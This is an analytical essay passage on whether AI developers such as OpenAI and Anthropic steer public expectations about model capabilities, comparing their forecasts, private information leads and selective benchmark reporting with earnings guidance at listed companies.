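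Testing for one-sided errors requires every forecast, including the dull ones, and can still miss some steering. Cohen and colleagues studied 19,676 firm-quarters between 2001 and 2011 in which managers gave guidance. The guidance was below the analysts' consensus 49% of the time and above it 39%, although the analysts were too low about as often as they were too high in those quarters. Yet upward and downward guidance differed very little in bias. Managers seem to have steered analysts partly by choosing when to give guidance. An AI developer could do the same by correcting people who expect too much but not those who expect too little. Its own forecasts might then all be honest and, taken together, unbiased.

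Cohen and colleagues considered the bias in both kinds of guidance too small to matter much, but it may affect whether companies beat forecasts. The median result in their data was above the manager's forecast by 0.04% of the share price, or one cent on a $25 share, which can be enough to turn a miss into a beat. (They used the midpoint of each range as the forecast, which Ciconte and colleagues found was often lower than what managers expected.) Cohen and colleagues also found that upward guidance was much less accurate, with roughly three times the mean squared error (the average squared difference between forecast and result). Detecting a small bias takes more forecasts when they are noisier, and forecasts of AI capabilities are probably noisier than forecasts of next quarter's profit.

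Another check is whether forecasts change with incentives. Richardson and colleagues found that firms beat forecasts more often when insiders were about to sell shares, which is hard to explain by general caution. Anthropic's listing makes a similar comparison possible, because its incentives changed on a known date while OpenAI remained private. If Anthropic's forecasts became easier to beat after November 2026 and OpenAI's did not, this would be weak evidence that having public shareholders mattered, since there are only two companies and many other things could change for one of them at the same time.

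Anyone using this test should first state which rule was under discussion, what the developer wanted to happen to it, and which direction the forecast should therefore lean. The table shows that developers may want to push regulators' expectations either up or down, so without a stated direction, either a high or a low forecast could seem to confirm that a developer was managing expectations. Giving different audiences different messages is also not enough evidence by itself. In Versano and Trueman's model, a single motive produced opposite biases in public and in private, and a company may have honest reasons to tell a security agency things that it keeps from reporters.

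Each innocent explanation leads one to expect something different:

- If developers made honest errors because progress surprised everyone, independent forecasters with nothing to sell should have missed by similar amounts, and so should the developers' own private forecasts.
- If a developer kept quiet for safety, it should have kept quiet whether outsiders expected too much or too little.
- Under competitive pressure, announcements should cluster around rivals' launches.
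- If lawyers were behind a silence, it should end, or at least ease, once the legal restriction does.

More than one of these explanations can be true at once, and a company can steer expectations while also having a respectable reason for secrecy. The useful evidence is therefore behavior that steering explains and the other explanations don't, such as a company breaking its silence only to correct forecasts that are too high.

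A critic can make a case about a single episode without passing all four tests. An internal message reading "tell them 65, we already have 80, the launch will look better" would prove the case even with no statistics. A claim about a company's habits would also require evidence of a pattern.

### Why eight beats out of ten prove little

People often argue from a run of surprises, so it helps to know how easily one can arise by chance. Take a forecaster with no bias, whose outcomes fall above or below the forecast with equal probability, like a coin toss. Ten forecasts can turn out in 2^10 = 1,024 equally likely ways. Of these, 45 contain exactly eight beats, 10 contain nine and 1 contains ten. The chance of at least eight beats is therefore

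(45 + 10 + 1) ÷ 1,024 = 5.5%.

That is unusual but not extraordinary, and shorter runs are even weaker evidence. A developer whose forecasts were unbiased would beat three out of three one time in eight. If five such developers each made ten forecasts, there would be about a 25% chance that at least one of them beat eight or more, and people would write about that developer rather than the others.

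Picking memorable cases makes this much worse, because a model that astonishes people gets headlines and one that falls slightly short of expectations is soon forgotten. Suppose an unbiased forecaster makes 20 forecasts, and a critic remembers ten of them, favoring those where the result beat the forecast. The critic can find eight beats whenever the full set contains at least eight, which happens 87% of the time. A list of "ten times the company surprised us" is therefore nearly worthless as evidence unless someone chose the ten cases before knowing the outcomes.

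The coin-toss calculation also assumes that the outcomes are independent, which is doubtful for AI. One general advance in training methods could lift every model in the same year above its forecast, and ten beats would then be closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

Even a fairly chosen and independent set of ten forecasts would reveal little about intent. A forecaster who deliberately sets every number low enough to be beaten 80% of the time has a 68% chance of having at least eight of the ten beaten. That is about 12 times the unbiased forecaster's chance, so such a record would be evidence that the forecasts ran low. But an honest pessimist whose forecasts are just as low has the same chance, so the record can't distinguish the two, however long it gets.

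A longer record would at least make luck an unlikely explanation. An unbiased forecaster has only about a 1 in 11,000 chance of beating 32 or more of its own forecasts out of 40 independent ones. But a developer that made four clear, dated forecasts a year would need ten years to make 40, and few AI benchmarks stay useful for that long.

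## How much developers know before the public does

A developer can steer outsiders' expectations about a model only if it knows something they don't. Unlike listed companies, developers don't report on a fixed schedule, so outsiders have to work out how long developers knew before the public did from dates that companies and reporters make public. In each of the five cases in the table, the developer knew by the first date and may have known earlier.

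| What the developer knew about | Known inside by | Public learned | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | August 2022 (end of training) | March 14, 2023 (release) | About 7 months |
| The research that led to o1 | November 2023 (first reports of "Q*") | September 2024 (first o1 models) | About 10 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | February 24, 2026 (internal deployment) | April 2026 (test results) | At least 5 weeks |
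| Anthropic's "Model 2" | July 15, 2026 (period its risk report covers) | August 14, 2026 (risk report) | At least 1 month |
| GPT-6 Astra's possible "critical" cyber abilities | August 7, 2026 (preliminary evidence) | September 6, 2026 (blog post) | 1 month |

### What the dates measure

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, and was released the following March (Guzman, 2023, *OpenAI releases a 'still limited' GPT-4*). People who first tried ChatGPT in November 2022 were using an older model, though OpenAI already had GPT-4.

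During the seven months before release, OpenAI's staff kept changing the model to make it more helpful and harder to misuse, and they were still testing the launch version four days before it came out. The company also began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, and more than 50 eventually took part, so a few dozen outsiders also knew about the model before the public did. From August onwards, OpenAI could know roughly how capable the underlying model was, and a forecaster would have wanted that information.

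The ten months for o1 are harder to interpret. In November 2023, news reports revealed an OpenAI research project called Q*. Buck and Anders's *How useful is the information you get* treats this as the start of o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, dates the first o1 models to September 2024. Ten months may understate OpenAI's head start over the public, because the project must have existed before reporters heard of it. It may also overstate it, because a promising method still has to be turned into a model, and outsiders at least had a name and some rumours.

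Knowing about this method early would have helped a forecaster a lot. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first o1 models, compared with 6 for models that don't reason in this way. Anyone who knew in early 2024 that the method worked had reason to expect the faster rise.

Buck and Anders put the gap between Mythos Preview's internal deployment and its published test results at one month, which is slightly too low. The leak on March 26, 30 days after internal deployment, revealed that the model existed but not how it scored.

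Developers' private lead is in knowledge, but even after the public learns of a model, it may wait a long time for access. In July 2025, OpenAI announced that a model had reached gold-medal level in olympiad mathematics. Acharya and Delaney point out in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that OpenAI launched GPT-5 that August but held the olympiad model back for months. Outsiders therefore knew about the ability but couldn't test how far it extended.

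The two most recent cases come from the companies' own disclosures. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic's staff were heavily using a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, the predecessor of Mythos 5.1. Anthropic called it a noticeable improvement for many internal tasks, but a smaller step than Mythos Preview had been. The company's account covered events only up to July 15, a month before publication. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that such a delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed like quite a while. OpenAI disclosed the finding about Astra in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) and said it had moved the model to more secure computers as a result.

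The leads of 2026 in the table are much shorter than the earlier ones, possibly because the table can include only leads that have ended. A seven-month lead that began in July 2026 would still be running in December, and nobody outside the company would know to list it. The public also got less access when the recent leads ended. Anyone with a subscription could try GPT-4 on release, whereas outsiders had to rely on Anthropic's claims about Model 2.

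### What inside information is worth

In a post for Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, Buck and Anders tried to estimate how useful inside information is, which dates alone don't show. Buck, who drafted the post, compares a job at a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, with all the private information that normally comes with it, to a crystal ball that shows everything Buck would otherwise know some months later. Buck's median guess is that the crystal ball would have to see 2.5 months ahead to be as useful as the job to someone trying to make AI go well.

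The figure is Buck's judgement after considering three kinds of inside knowledge. The most valuable is knowledge of how companies train models to behave as intended, and how they react when a model doesn't. Early knowledge of capabilities comes second. Knowledge of technical advances comes last, because developers who publish their models' weights are not far behind, and outsiders can learn many of the same methods from those developers.

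One exception is that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the "Chinchilla" scaling laws before DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published them. These laws describe how best to divide computing power between a larger model and more training data, and knowing them would have helped outsiders predict progress. Buck also asked company employees for estimates and got a similar median, but the poll was informal, and the post calls for a proper survey.

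So 2.5 months is not an average lead on capabilities, and it understates the disadvantage of most outsiders. Buck hears industry rumours and talks to company researchers all the time, while a journalist or a legislator's aide knows much less. Employees see only their own company's secrets, and not all of those, because companies keep some teams' work from others. Buck guesses that a technical employee's knowledge is more than halfway from an outside researcher's to the chief executive's. On that estimate, the chief executive, who often makes the public forecasts, has the longest lead.

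At 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, a 2.5-month lead amounts to roughly 3 points of progress, and a seven-month lead to roughly 8. For comparison, OpenAI's o3 scored 4.4 points more than o1, whose full version came out four months earlier.

Buck and Anders expect developers' lead over the public to shrink in the near term. A company with close rivals loses business if it holds back its best model, and they doubt that OpenAI could still afford to keep a leading model to itself for seven months. They expect the lead to grow if one company pulls well ahead of its rivals, perhaps because its AI is speeding up its own research. That company could keep its best model for internal work and sell a weaker one without losing customers. Outsiders might also hear less gossip. If companies sell finished applications instead of direct access to their models, outsiders will learn less about those models,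 even after a release.

### When progress speeds up

When progress speeds up, a lead of the same length also contains more that outsiders don't know. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 measuring the pace of progress at Anthropic. It saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and dated each model by the day it became available to most employees. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. If the pace on Epoch AI's index doubled too, Buck's 2.5 months would correspond to about 6 points instead of 3.

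The estimate is uncertain. The speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Readers can't check much of the reasoning because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. That is a plausible commercial reason, and it would apply whether outsiders expected too much or too little.

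METR's access also allowed a rare comparison of what a developer told the public with what it thought in private. In its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic's safety policy uses a doubling as a warning threshold. Brinsa reports that the company's central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but still thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models of mid-July had plausibly crossed the threshold already.

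Anthropic's private estimate didn't quite contradict its public statement, because its best guess was also below 2. Anthropic also admitted publicly that it was less confident than before, since its models were outgrowing its best internal tests. But it didn't tell readers how close the estimate was to 2, and METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". A company trying to avoid alarm would choose the same wording as one simply reporting whether it had crossed the threshold. Cotra (2026) noted in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that by early November, Anthropic was telling investors in its share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

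Outside testers can learn about a developer's unreleased capabilities without the public learning about them any sooner. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models in February and March 2026. Any of the four could have withdrawn without the public finding out, provided it had not yet approved the use of its private information. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies' capabilities, so a forecaster would have learned little about which one was ahead.

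### Reports of much stronger models

On November 24, 2026, Mills reported for Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed such models could be released safely. If so, the current lead could be much larger than the ones in the table. Mills cited more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, a large number for a story of this kind, but identified none of them.

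But Mills gave no test scores for the unreleased models, so "far more powerful" could mean a few points on Epoch AI's index or a few dozen. The report also doesn't say when staff first had the models, so nobody can calculate how long the lead has lasted. Employees who want their companies to slow down also have a reason to stress how strong the models are. In the replies Mills quotes, both companies discussed safety, and neither disputed that much stronger models exist. OpenAI mentioned new requirements that could delay releases, and Anthropic acknowledged that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

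An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. This shows that at least one unreleased model is very strong in mathematics, but not how far a released model would have got with the same time and computing power.

Buck and Anders predicted a longer private lead if one company got so far ahead that it no longer needed to release its best model. In Mills's account, two competing companies are both holding models back because they have struggled to make them safe enough. The companies were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If they do, the private lead will not end with a public release, and the public will learn what the models can do only from company disclosures and employee leaks.

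### What OpenAI has disclosed

Developers disclose a good deal about their internal progress, so it is too simple to say that they conceal it. In its September post, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" and described how its researchers used coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code with limited supervision. By mid-August, the agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour workdays of work for every workday of human labour in the research organisation. Before June, the agents' total running time was still less than the humans' total working time. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. These figures were about three weeks old when OpenAI published them.

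OpenAI followed this on November 18 with *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded 79% of the time at checking on training runs, but failed 75% of the time at complex programming for inference, the running of trained models. Some researchers' agents used up to $23,000 worth of computing a day.

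OpenAI probably wasn't trying to keep outsiders' expectations low, since it published the 46%, or trying only to impress them, since it also published the 75%. It says it wants an informed public debate, and it has argued that the law should require developers to track this kind of progress in public. It was also trying to raise money in November, and investors may well have read the same figures as good news.

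However, OpenAI chose what to measure, which left it plenty of room to be selective. Most of these figures describe how its staff work, not how strong its next model will be. A reader who knows that agents do three workdays for every human workday still can't tell what the next release will score on a benchmark. OpenAI warned in September that the overall pace of progress probably would not match these measures.

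### Insiders are surprised too

One objection is that insiders often fail to see advances coming. Buck and Anders mention ChatGPT, whose success seems to have surprised everyone, including the people who had worked on it. They also mention V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which was much better than most people expected, including staff at American AI companies. Mills's sources said that recent breakthroughs at OpenAI and Anthropic had shocked researchers. Insiders can also expect too much. The Decoder, a news site, reported that OpenAI's chief scientist found AI progress surprisingly slow.

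These examples make honest error more believable, but most of them don't show that developers misjudge models they have already tested. OpenAI's staff had used ChatGPT before its launch and could see what it did. They mainly failed to predict how the public would react. DeepSeek V3 was another company's model, and American developers had no inside information about it. The recent breakthroughs may have shocked researchers at first, but once they had seen the results, they knew something the public did not.

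A developer's private lead begins only when it learns of a capability, so how much the lead helps it shape a forecast depends on how far ahead the forecast looks. Managers of listed companies get analysts to lower their forecasts within a single quarter, and a one-month lead would give a developer enough time to do something similar before a launch. The same lead would help much less with a forecast for three years ahead, because no model from that year exists yet to test.

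Even then, developers know somewhat more than the public. The Decoder quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, describing GPT-5.5 as the result of a two-year research effort. For much of that time, senior staff at OpenAI presumably knew which methods the company was pursuing and how early trials were going, though not how good the finished model would be.

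## Low forecasts and targets that can be met

A company can beat expectations by setting a low forecast or announcing a target it already expects to meet. Listed firms publish forecasts regularly in their quarterly guidance, but AI developers' forecasts are scattered across interviews, posts on X and occasional company statements. The table covers nine of these forecasts. A positive error means that AI did better, or got there sooner, than the speaker forecast. The column on private knowledge is mostly inferred from what each company was working on at the time. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at almost any mental task.

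| Date and speaker | Forecast | Audience | What the speaker probably knew | Outcome | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2023, Altman | People who expect GPT-4 to be AGI will be disappointed | Technology investors and founders | How good GPT-4 was | GPT-4 came out in March and was not AGI | None on AGI; "disappointed" is too loose to score |
| January 2024, Altman | GPT-5 "will be okay" | Journalists at Davos | Research plans and perhaps early experiments | GPT-5 came out in August 2025 | Too loose to score |
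| January 20, 2025, Altman | No AGI next month; cut expectations "100x" | Followers on X | Which products were close to launch | No AGI, but two new tools | None on AGI; "100x" has no scale |
| February 27, 2025, Altman | GPT-4.5 "won't crush benchmarks" | Followers on X | The model's test scores | OpenAI released it that day | A description, not a forecast |
| March 10, 2025, Amodei | AI will write 90% of code in three to six months, and perhaps nearly all in twelve | Foreign policy specialists | How much code Claude wrote at Anthropic | Largely true at Anthropic; 20–40% at most other businesses | Negative for code in general, near zero at Anthropic |
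| October 28, 2025, OpenAI | An AI "research intern" by September 2026 | Public livestream | Internal plans and unreleased models | OpenAI declared the goal met on September 6, 2026 | Near zero, by OpenAI's own measurements |
| November 6, 2025, OpenAI | "Very small discoveries" in 2026 | The public and policymakers | Its own research results | Progress in research-level mathematics by April 2026 | Probably positive, but "very small" is loose |
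| January 2026, Amodei | Models might do most or all of software engineers' work in six to 12 months | Business and political leaders at Davos | How Anthropic's engineers were working | Open until January 2027 | Not yet known |
| January 2026, Hassabis | A 50% chance of AI with all human cognitive abilities by the end of the decade | The same | Google's research | Open | Not yet known, and a single outcome can't settle a 50% forecast |

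People remembered these statements partly because of what happened later, so counting how many were too high or too low would prove little. Their wording and circumstances are more informative.

### Altman's warnings about hype

Altman had the best opportunity to mislead the public about GPT-4 in January 2023, five months after OpenAI finished training it and two months before its release. He was interviewed that month at an event run by StrictlyVC, a venture capital newsletter. According to a machine transcript, hello-ai-forum's *OpenAI Sam Altman Interview (2023/01/19)*, the interviewer asked about a chart on Twitter comparing GPT-3.5 with what people expected of GPT-4. Altman said the chart was wrong, called the rumours ridiculous and added, "People are begging to be disappointed. And they will be."

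Altman went on to explain that people seemed to expect "an actual AGI" and said, correctly, that OpenAI didn't have one. Without that explanation, the line sounds like a forecast that GPT-4 would be modest. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter about AI, connects the remark to a rumour that GPT-4 would have 100 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. It puts the real figure at about 1.8 trillion.

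Still, Altman didn't say how much better GPT-4 was than the model people already had, which was what a forecaster most needed to know. Someone with sensible expectations could have mistakenly lowered them after hearing the remark. Altman did give a reason for saying little, which was that OpenAI would release GPT-4 once it was confident that it could do so safely, and would hold back new technology for longer than people wanted. Altman also admitted to having misjudged the public before. He had expected people to see ChatGPT coming, because outside programmers had been able to use the model behind it for about ten months before its release.

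A year later, Altman told journalists at Davos that GPT-5 "will be okay", and said in another interview there that it would be much smarter than earlier models. The Algorithmic Bridge accused Altman of alternately raising and calming expectations to suit the business. That may be right, but it is hard to test, because any statement Altman makes will either raise expectations or calm them. Almost any model that OpenAI might have released 19 months later could also have been called "okay".

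Altman's plainest attempt to lower expectations came on January 20, 2025, after rumours that OpenAI had secretly built AGI. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Altman tells followers to "chill and cut expectations 100x"* (2025) quotes his post, in which he said that OpenAI had not built AGI and would not deploy it the next month. Altman had helped to create the excitement. Fortune (2025) pointed to his post from less than three weeks earlier, "Near the singularity; unclear which side," which refers to the point at which AI overtakes human intelligence.

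Nobody can score a request to divide expectations by 100 for accuracy. OpenAI released two new tools afterwards, Operator and Deep Research, as the technology site BGR noted. A follower who took the request literally would therefore have underestimated the company. But the rumours were about AGI, and anyone who believed them had good reason to expect less.

Four weeks later, Altman was raising expectations again. On February 17, Altman posted that GPT-4.5 had given testers more of a "feel the AGI" moment than expected, as quoted by BGR. Ten days later, on the day of the release, Altman warned that the model "won't crush benchmarks", which Fortune (2025) described as an effort to tamp down expectations. Mowshowitz's *On GPT-4.5* quotes more of that post, in which Altman also listed as bad news that the model was giant and expensive. A warning on release day came too late to be a walk-down.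 A company trying to look good against low expectations would have given the warning first and the praise at launch.

Altman had also said that February that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 would arrive in "weeks/months". Nusca (2025), in *What caused OpenAI's $19.6 billion pivot*, called this "guidance", the term financial reporters use for a company's earnings forecast. GPT-4.5 came out later that month and GPT-5 in August. Altman was right, but "weeks/months" was vague enough to fit almost any schedule.

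### Forecasts about code and discoveries

Amodei's best-known forecast was much easier to get wrong. On March 10, 2025, Amodei told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign policy institute, that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and "may" be writing essentially all of it in twelve. The three-to-six-month window comes from the official transcript, the Council's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). Fortune (2026) later gave the window as six to nine months, which would have allowed Amodei three more months.

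The forecast period ended in September 2025. Fortune reported the following January that the forecast had largely come true at Anthropic, but that AI was writing only about 20% to 40% of the code at most other businesses. For code in general, the result was therefore 50 to 70 percentage points below the forecast, even with four extra months. In an interview that the podcaster Patel published in early 2026 as *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei said the forecast had come true "at least at some places", including Anthropic and many users of its models. The twelve-month forecast is harder to judge because it used the word "may", but in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, in June 2026, Amodei was still writing of "most of the code at major AI companies".

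Anthropic sells coding tools, so a high forecast was good for business. It also helped Amodei's case that evening for keeping advanced chips out of China. But his mistake looks like one that an honest insider would make. He could see how quickly programmers at Anthropic were handing work to Claude, and that part of the forecast held up. He had no special knowledge of how quickly banks and food distributors would do the same.

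Amodei also told Patel that people had wrongly taken the forecast to mean that companies would need 90% fewer programmers. He called the share of lines written by AI "a very weak criterion" and listed harder ones. A model might write all the code, then do 90% of a software engineer's whole job, including testing and writing memos, then do all of today's job. Demand for engineers would fall by 90% only after that. These distinctions are sensible, but Amodei gave the Council's audience only a brief version of them, saying that programmers would still have to make the design decisions.

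OpenAI probably missed in the other direction, with a forecast that was too low. In *AI progress and recommendations*, published on November 6, 2025, the company expected AI to be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026 and was "pretty confident" of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. In April 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in the interview *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code* that the company's models were making progress into research-level mathematics. "Very small" has no exact meaning, but Pachocki was describing progress made with most of the forecast year still to come.

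Of the forecasts in the table, this one looks most like a deliberate underestimate, and OpenAI had a possible motive. In the same post, it argued that almost all uses of current AI should face minimal additional regulation, and modest forecasts support that argument. But the post also said that OpenAI's systems seemed closer to 80% than to 20% of the way to an AI researcher, and that the company treated the risks of superintelligence as potentially catastrophic. A company trying to calm regulators would probably have left out both remarks.

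In the same interview, Pachocki called the previous few months' progress in research mathematics a "very interesting update". People don't usually update on something they already expected, so this is some evidence that OpenAI privately believed what it wrote in November, though it is only one phrase from a podcast.

### Amodei and Hassabis at Davos

In January 2026, Amodei appeared at Davos with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. According to the World Economic Forum transcript, Amodei said that some engineers at Anthropic no longer wrote code and only edited what the model produced. He also said that models might be six to 12 months from doing "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do from end to end.

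Amodei hedged the Davos estimate with "I think, I don't know". In the interview with Patel a few weeks later, Amodei expected AI to be able to do coding from end to end in "one or two years". The two estimates can be consistent, if the first was a guess at when this might happen and the second a date by which Amodei felt nearly sure it would. But admirers and critics can each quote the one that suits them. If models manage it in November 2027, the Davos estimate will have been ten months too early, but the one given to Patel will have been correct.

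Hassabis stood by his earlier estimate of a 50% chance that a system with all human cognitive abilities would exist by the end of the decade. He argued that code and mathematics are easier to automate because one can check the answers, whereas checking a prediction in chemistry or physics may require an experiment. He also thought that AI might still need "one or two missing ingredients", such as the ability to come up with a good question or theory.

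The two forecasts differ less than they seem, because Amodei's was about one profession and Hassabis's was about everything people can do with their minds. Their real disagreement was over whether a model would reach the level of a Nobel laureate in many fields by 2026 or 2027. The moderator asked whether Amodei still expected this, and he thought the prediction would not be far off.

Both men lead companies that sell AI, and they were talking to the same people at the same time, so the audience can't explain why one was bolder. The reason might be financial, since Anthropic depended on outside investors that winter, while Google could pay for its research with income from its other businesses. Or the two men may have just disagreed, as researchers without shares to sell also do.

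### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI gave its most specific forecast on October 28, 2025, the day it announced that a non-profit foundation would control a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. On a livestream that day, Pachocki said OpenAI's internal goals were to have "quite capable AI research interns" by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. The Information called this a "very specific prediction".

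OpenAI set specific dates for vaguely defined goals. According to the transcript *Sam, Jakub, and Wojciech on the future of OpenAI with audience Q&A* (2025), the interns would "meaningfully accelerate" OpenAI's researchers by using a lot of computing power. Pachocki did not say by how much, on which tasks, or who would judge. He warned that the dates might be quite wrong, but said the intern was "actually quite close". Altman called the goal plausible and recalled that OpenAI had missed earlier goals "miserably".

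OpenAI had committed to spending about $1.4 trillion on infrastructure over many years, and Altman said it would need much more if Pachocki's research succeeded. According to OpenAI's write-up of a company forum, the new structure makes such sums easier to raise. So the company had reason to announce a goal that sounded ambitious but that it would not miss in front of its investors.

In the April interview, Pachocki was more precise about what would count as a research intern. It would differ from a full researcher in how long it could work mostly alone and how exactly people had to specify the task. It could carry out a particular idea for improving a model or for running a test differently. Pachocki thought OpenAI already had the pieces and mostly needed to put them together. Nobody would be able to tell the system simply to "go solve alignment" that year.

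On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the goal "according to our measurements". It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and announced the result. That is all true, and a listed company's managers would not be allowed to audit its accounts. But the September definition is close to what Pachocki had said in April, so OpenAI doesn't seem to have invented it at the last minute to fit the results.

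The measurements don't fully show that the definition has been met. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether its agents had succeeded at researchers' tasks, and counted only tasks whose outcome the classifier could determine. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range, which is a day's work at most, had needed at least one human intervention. The definition allows for this, since an intern works under direction, but it means that completing "a few days" of work could involve a good deal of help. OpenAI also reported a record number of experiments per active experimenter in August, but acknowledged that its computing power had grown a lot too.

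Some coverage made the results sound stronger than they were. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, wrote that agents were producing more than three days of research output for each day humans worked. But OpenAI's figure of 3.1 measured the agents' effort, in hours of running time. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explained that the figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

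By the September definition, OpenAI had aimed somewhat beyond the public trend. In October 2025, Pachocki said that current models could do tasks that would take a person about five hours. If that length had doubled every seven months, the trend that Bengio and colleagues cite, it would have reached 5 × 2^(10.3/7), or about 14 hours, by September 6. This is less than two working days, while "a few days" suggests 24 hours of work or more. The comparison is rough because Pachocki's figure drew on programming contests and the trend comes from software tasks.

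The target was much easier to meet as worded in October. Pachocki said in April that OpenAI was already using Codex, its coding agent, for most of its actual coding. A generous judge could have decided then that AI was meaningfully accelerating the researchers and that OpenAI had met the goal five months early.

OpenAI's research intern goal was probably both an honest plan and a target the company could hardly miss. OpenAI gave the date ten months ahead, described the goal in similar terms along the way and announced success in the month it had named. This suggests an honest plan, because a manager who lowballs usually expects to beat the target. The timing is only weak evidence, though, because OpenAI also decided when to announce. The target was hard to miss because nobody outside the company could say in October 2025 what would count as failure.

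OpenAI published the news alongside an essay in which Pachocki, according to Kahn, warned of growing dangers and hoped for voluntary slowdowns across the industry. Investors may have liked the news, but the essay was an odd thing to publish with it if OpenAI only wanted to impress them.

The March 2028 goal has already changed once. In June 2026, OpenAI wrote that by then it "may have a significant fraction" of its research done by AI systems in tandem with its own staff. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* treated this as a retreat from full automation and left open whether the reasons were technical or social. In September, OpenAI was again promising an "automated AI researcher". The June version would be far easier to meet, because agents were already doing about three-quarters of the work in OpenAI's research organisation by August,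 measured in hours of effort (3.1 ÷ 4.1 = 76%).

### Which way the record leans

The record is not consistently too low or too high. Five of the nine statements contain a claim that one can score at least roughly. Altman correctly said twice that AGI was not about to appear, and OpenAI met its intern goal by its own measurements. Amodei's forecast about code was too high, and OpenAI's forecast about discoveries was probably too low. Five claims would be too few to reveal a bias anyway.

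None of the nine statements comes with an internal score or message that contradicts it. The closest case is GPT-4, where Altman certainly knew more than the audience, but he withheld good news without denying it.

Incentives don't explain the pattern well either. If Altman wanted launches to beat low expectations, the posts about the singularity and "feel the AGI" were badly timed. In 2023 and 2025, Altman corrected people who expected too much, which is one way to steer expectations without making a false forecast. But Altman then raised expectations for GPT-4.5 without being prompted. Amodei has made bold forecasts to foreign policy specialists, executives and podcast listeners. This suggests that Amodei doesn't tailor the message to each audience, though high expectations could help Anthropic with all of them.

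Innocent explanations fit at least as well, since Altman was answering false rumours, Amodei generalised from Anthropic to everyone else, and mathematical progress seems to have surprised OpenAI. Loose wording protects a speaker even when it is not deliberate, and it will make the next forecast hard to score too. Amodei's twelve months end in January 2027, and a fair judgement would require listing what software engineers do from end to end and deciding how much of it counts as "most".

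## Showing selected results from unreleased models

Executives' forecasts are often too vague to score, but a selective preview usually includes exact numbers. Once the developer releases the model, outsiders can run the same tests and compare the results. *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, a July 2024 guide by Chan, found that specific claims about benchmark scores were almost always correct, although headline claims were often misleading. An accurate score can mislead because the developer chooses the task, the version of the model, the amount of computing power and the rival models in the comparison.

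Chan's examples are old, but they show how developers can present results selectively. OpenAI's 2024 announcement of GPT-4o covered only six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had used for Claude 3 Opus, and Chan wondered whether GPT-4o did worse on the others. OpenAI also reported that GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, but it had let GPT-4o reason step by step before answering, while the rival models in the comparison had answered directly. Under the same conditions as the rivals, GPT-4o scored 87.2%. Anthropic had compared Claude 3 Opus with the original GPT-4 of March 2023, although newer versions were available, including GPT-4 Turbo, which beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks where Chan found scores for both models.

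Developers can also get these details wrong by accident. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, Fortune (2026) compared snapshots of the web page. A score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78% within three hours, then rose to 83% the next day. Because the score moved in both directions, these changes were probably not an attempt to rig the comparison. Astra's own score on ARC-AGI-3, a puzzle benchmark, rose from 98.6% in the draft that reporters received to 99.99% in the published post. OpenAI said adjustments between draft and final version were normal.

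The computing budget matters most for reasoning models, which can work on a problem for longer, or try it many times and choose among the answers. A developer can therefore get a higher score in a demonstration by using more computing than it could afford to give every customer.

### OpenAI's o3

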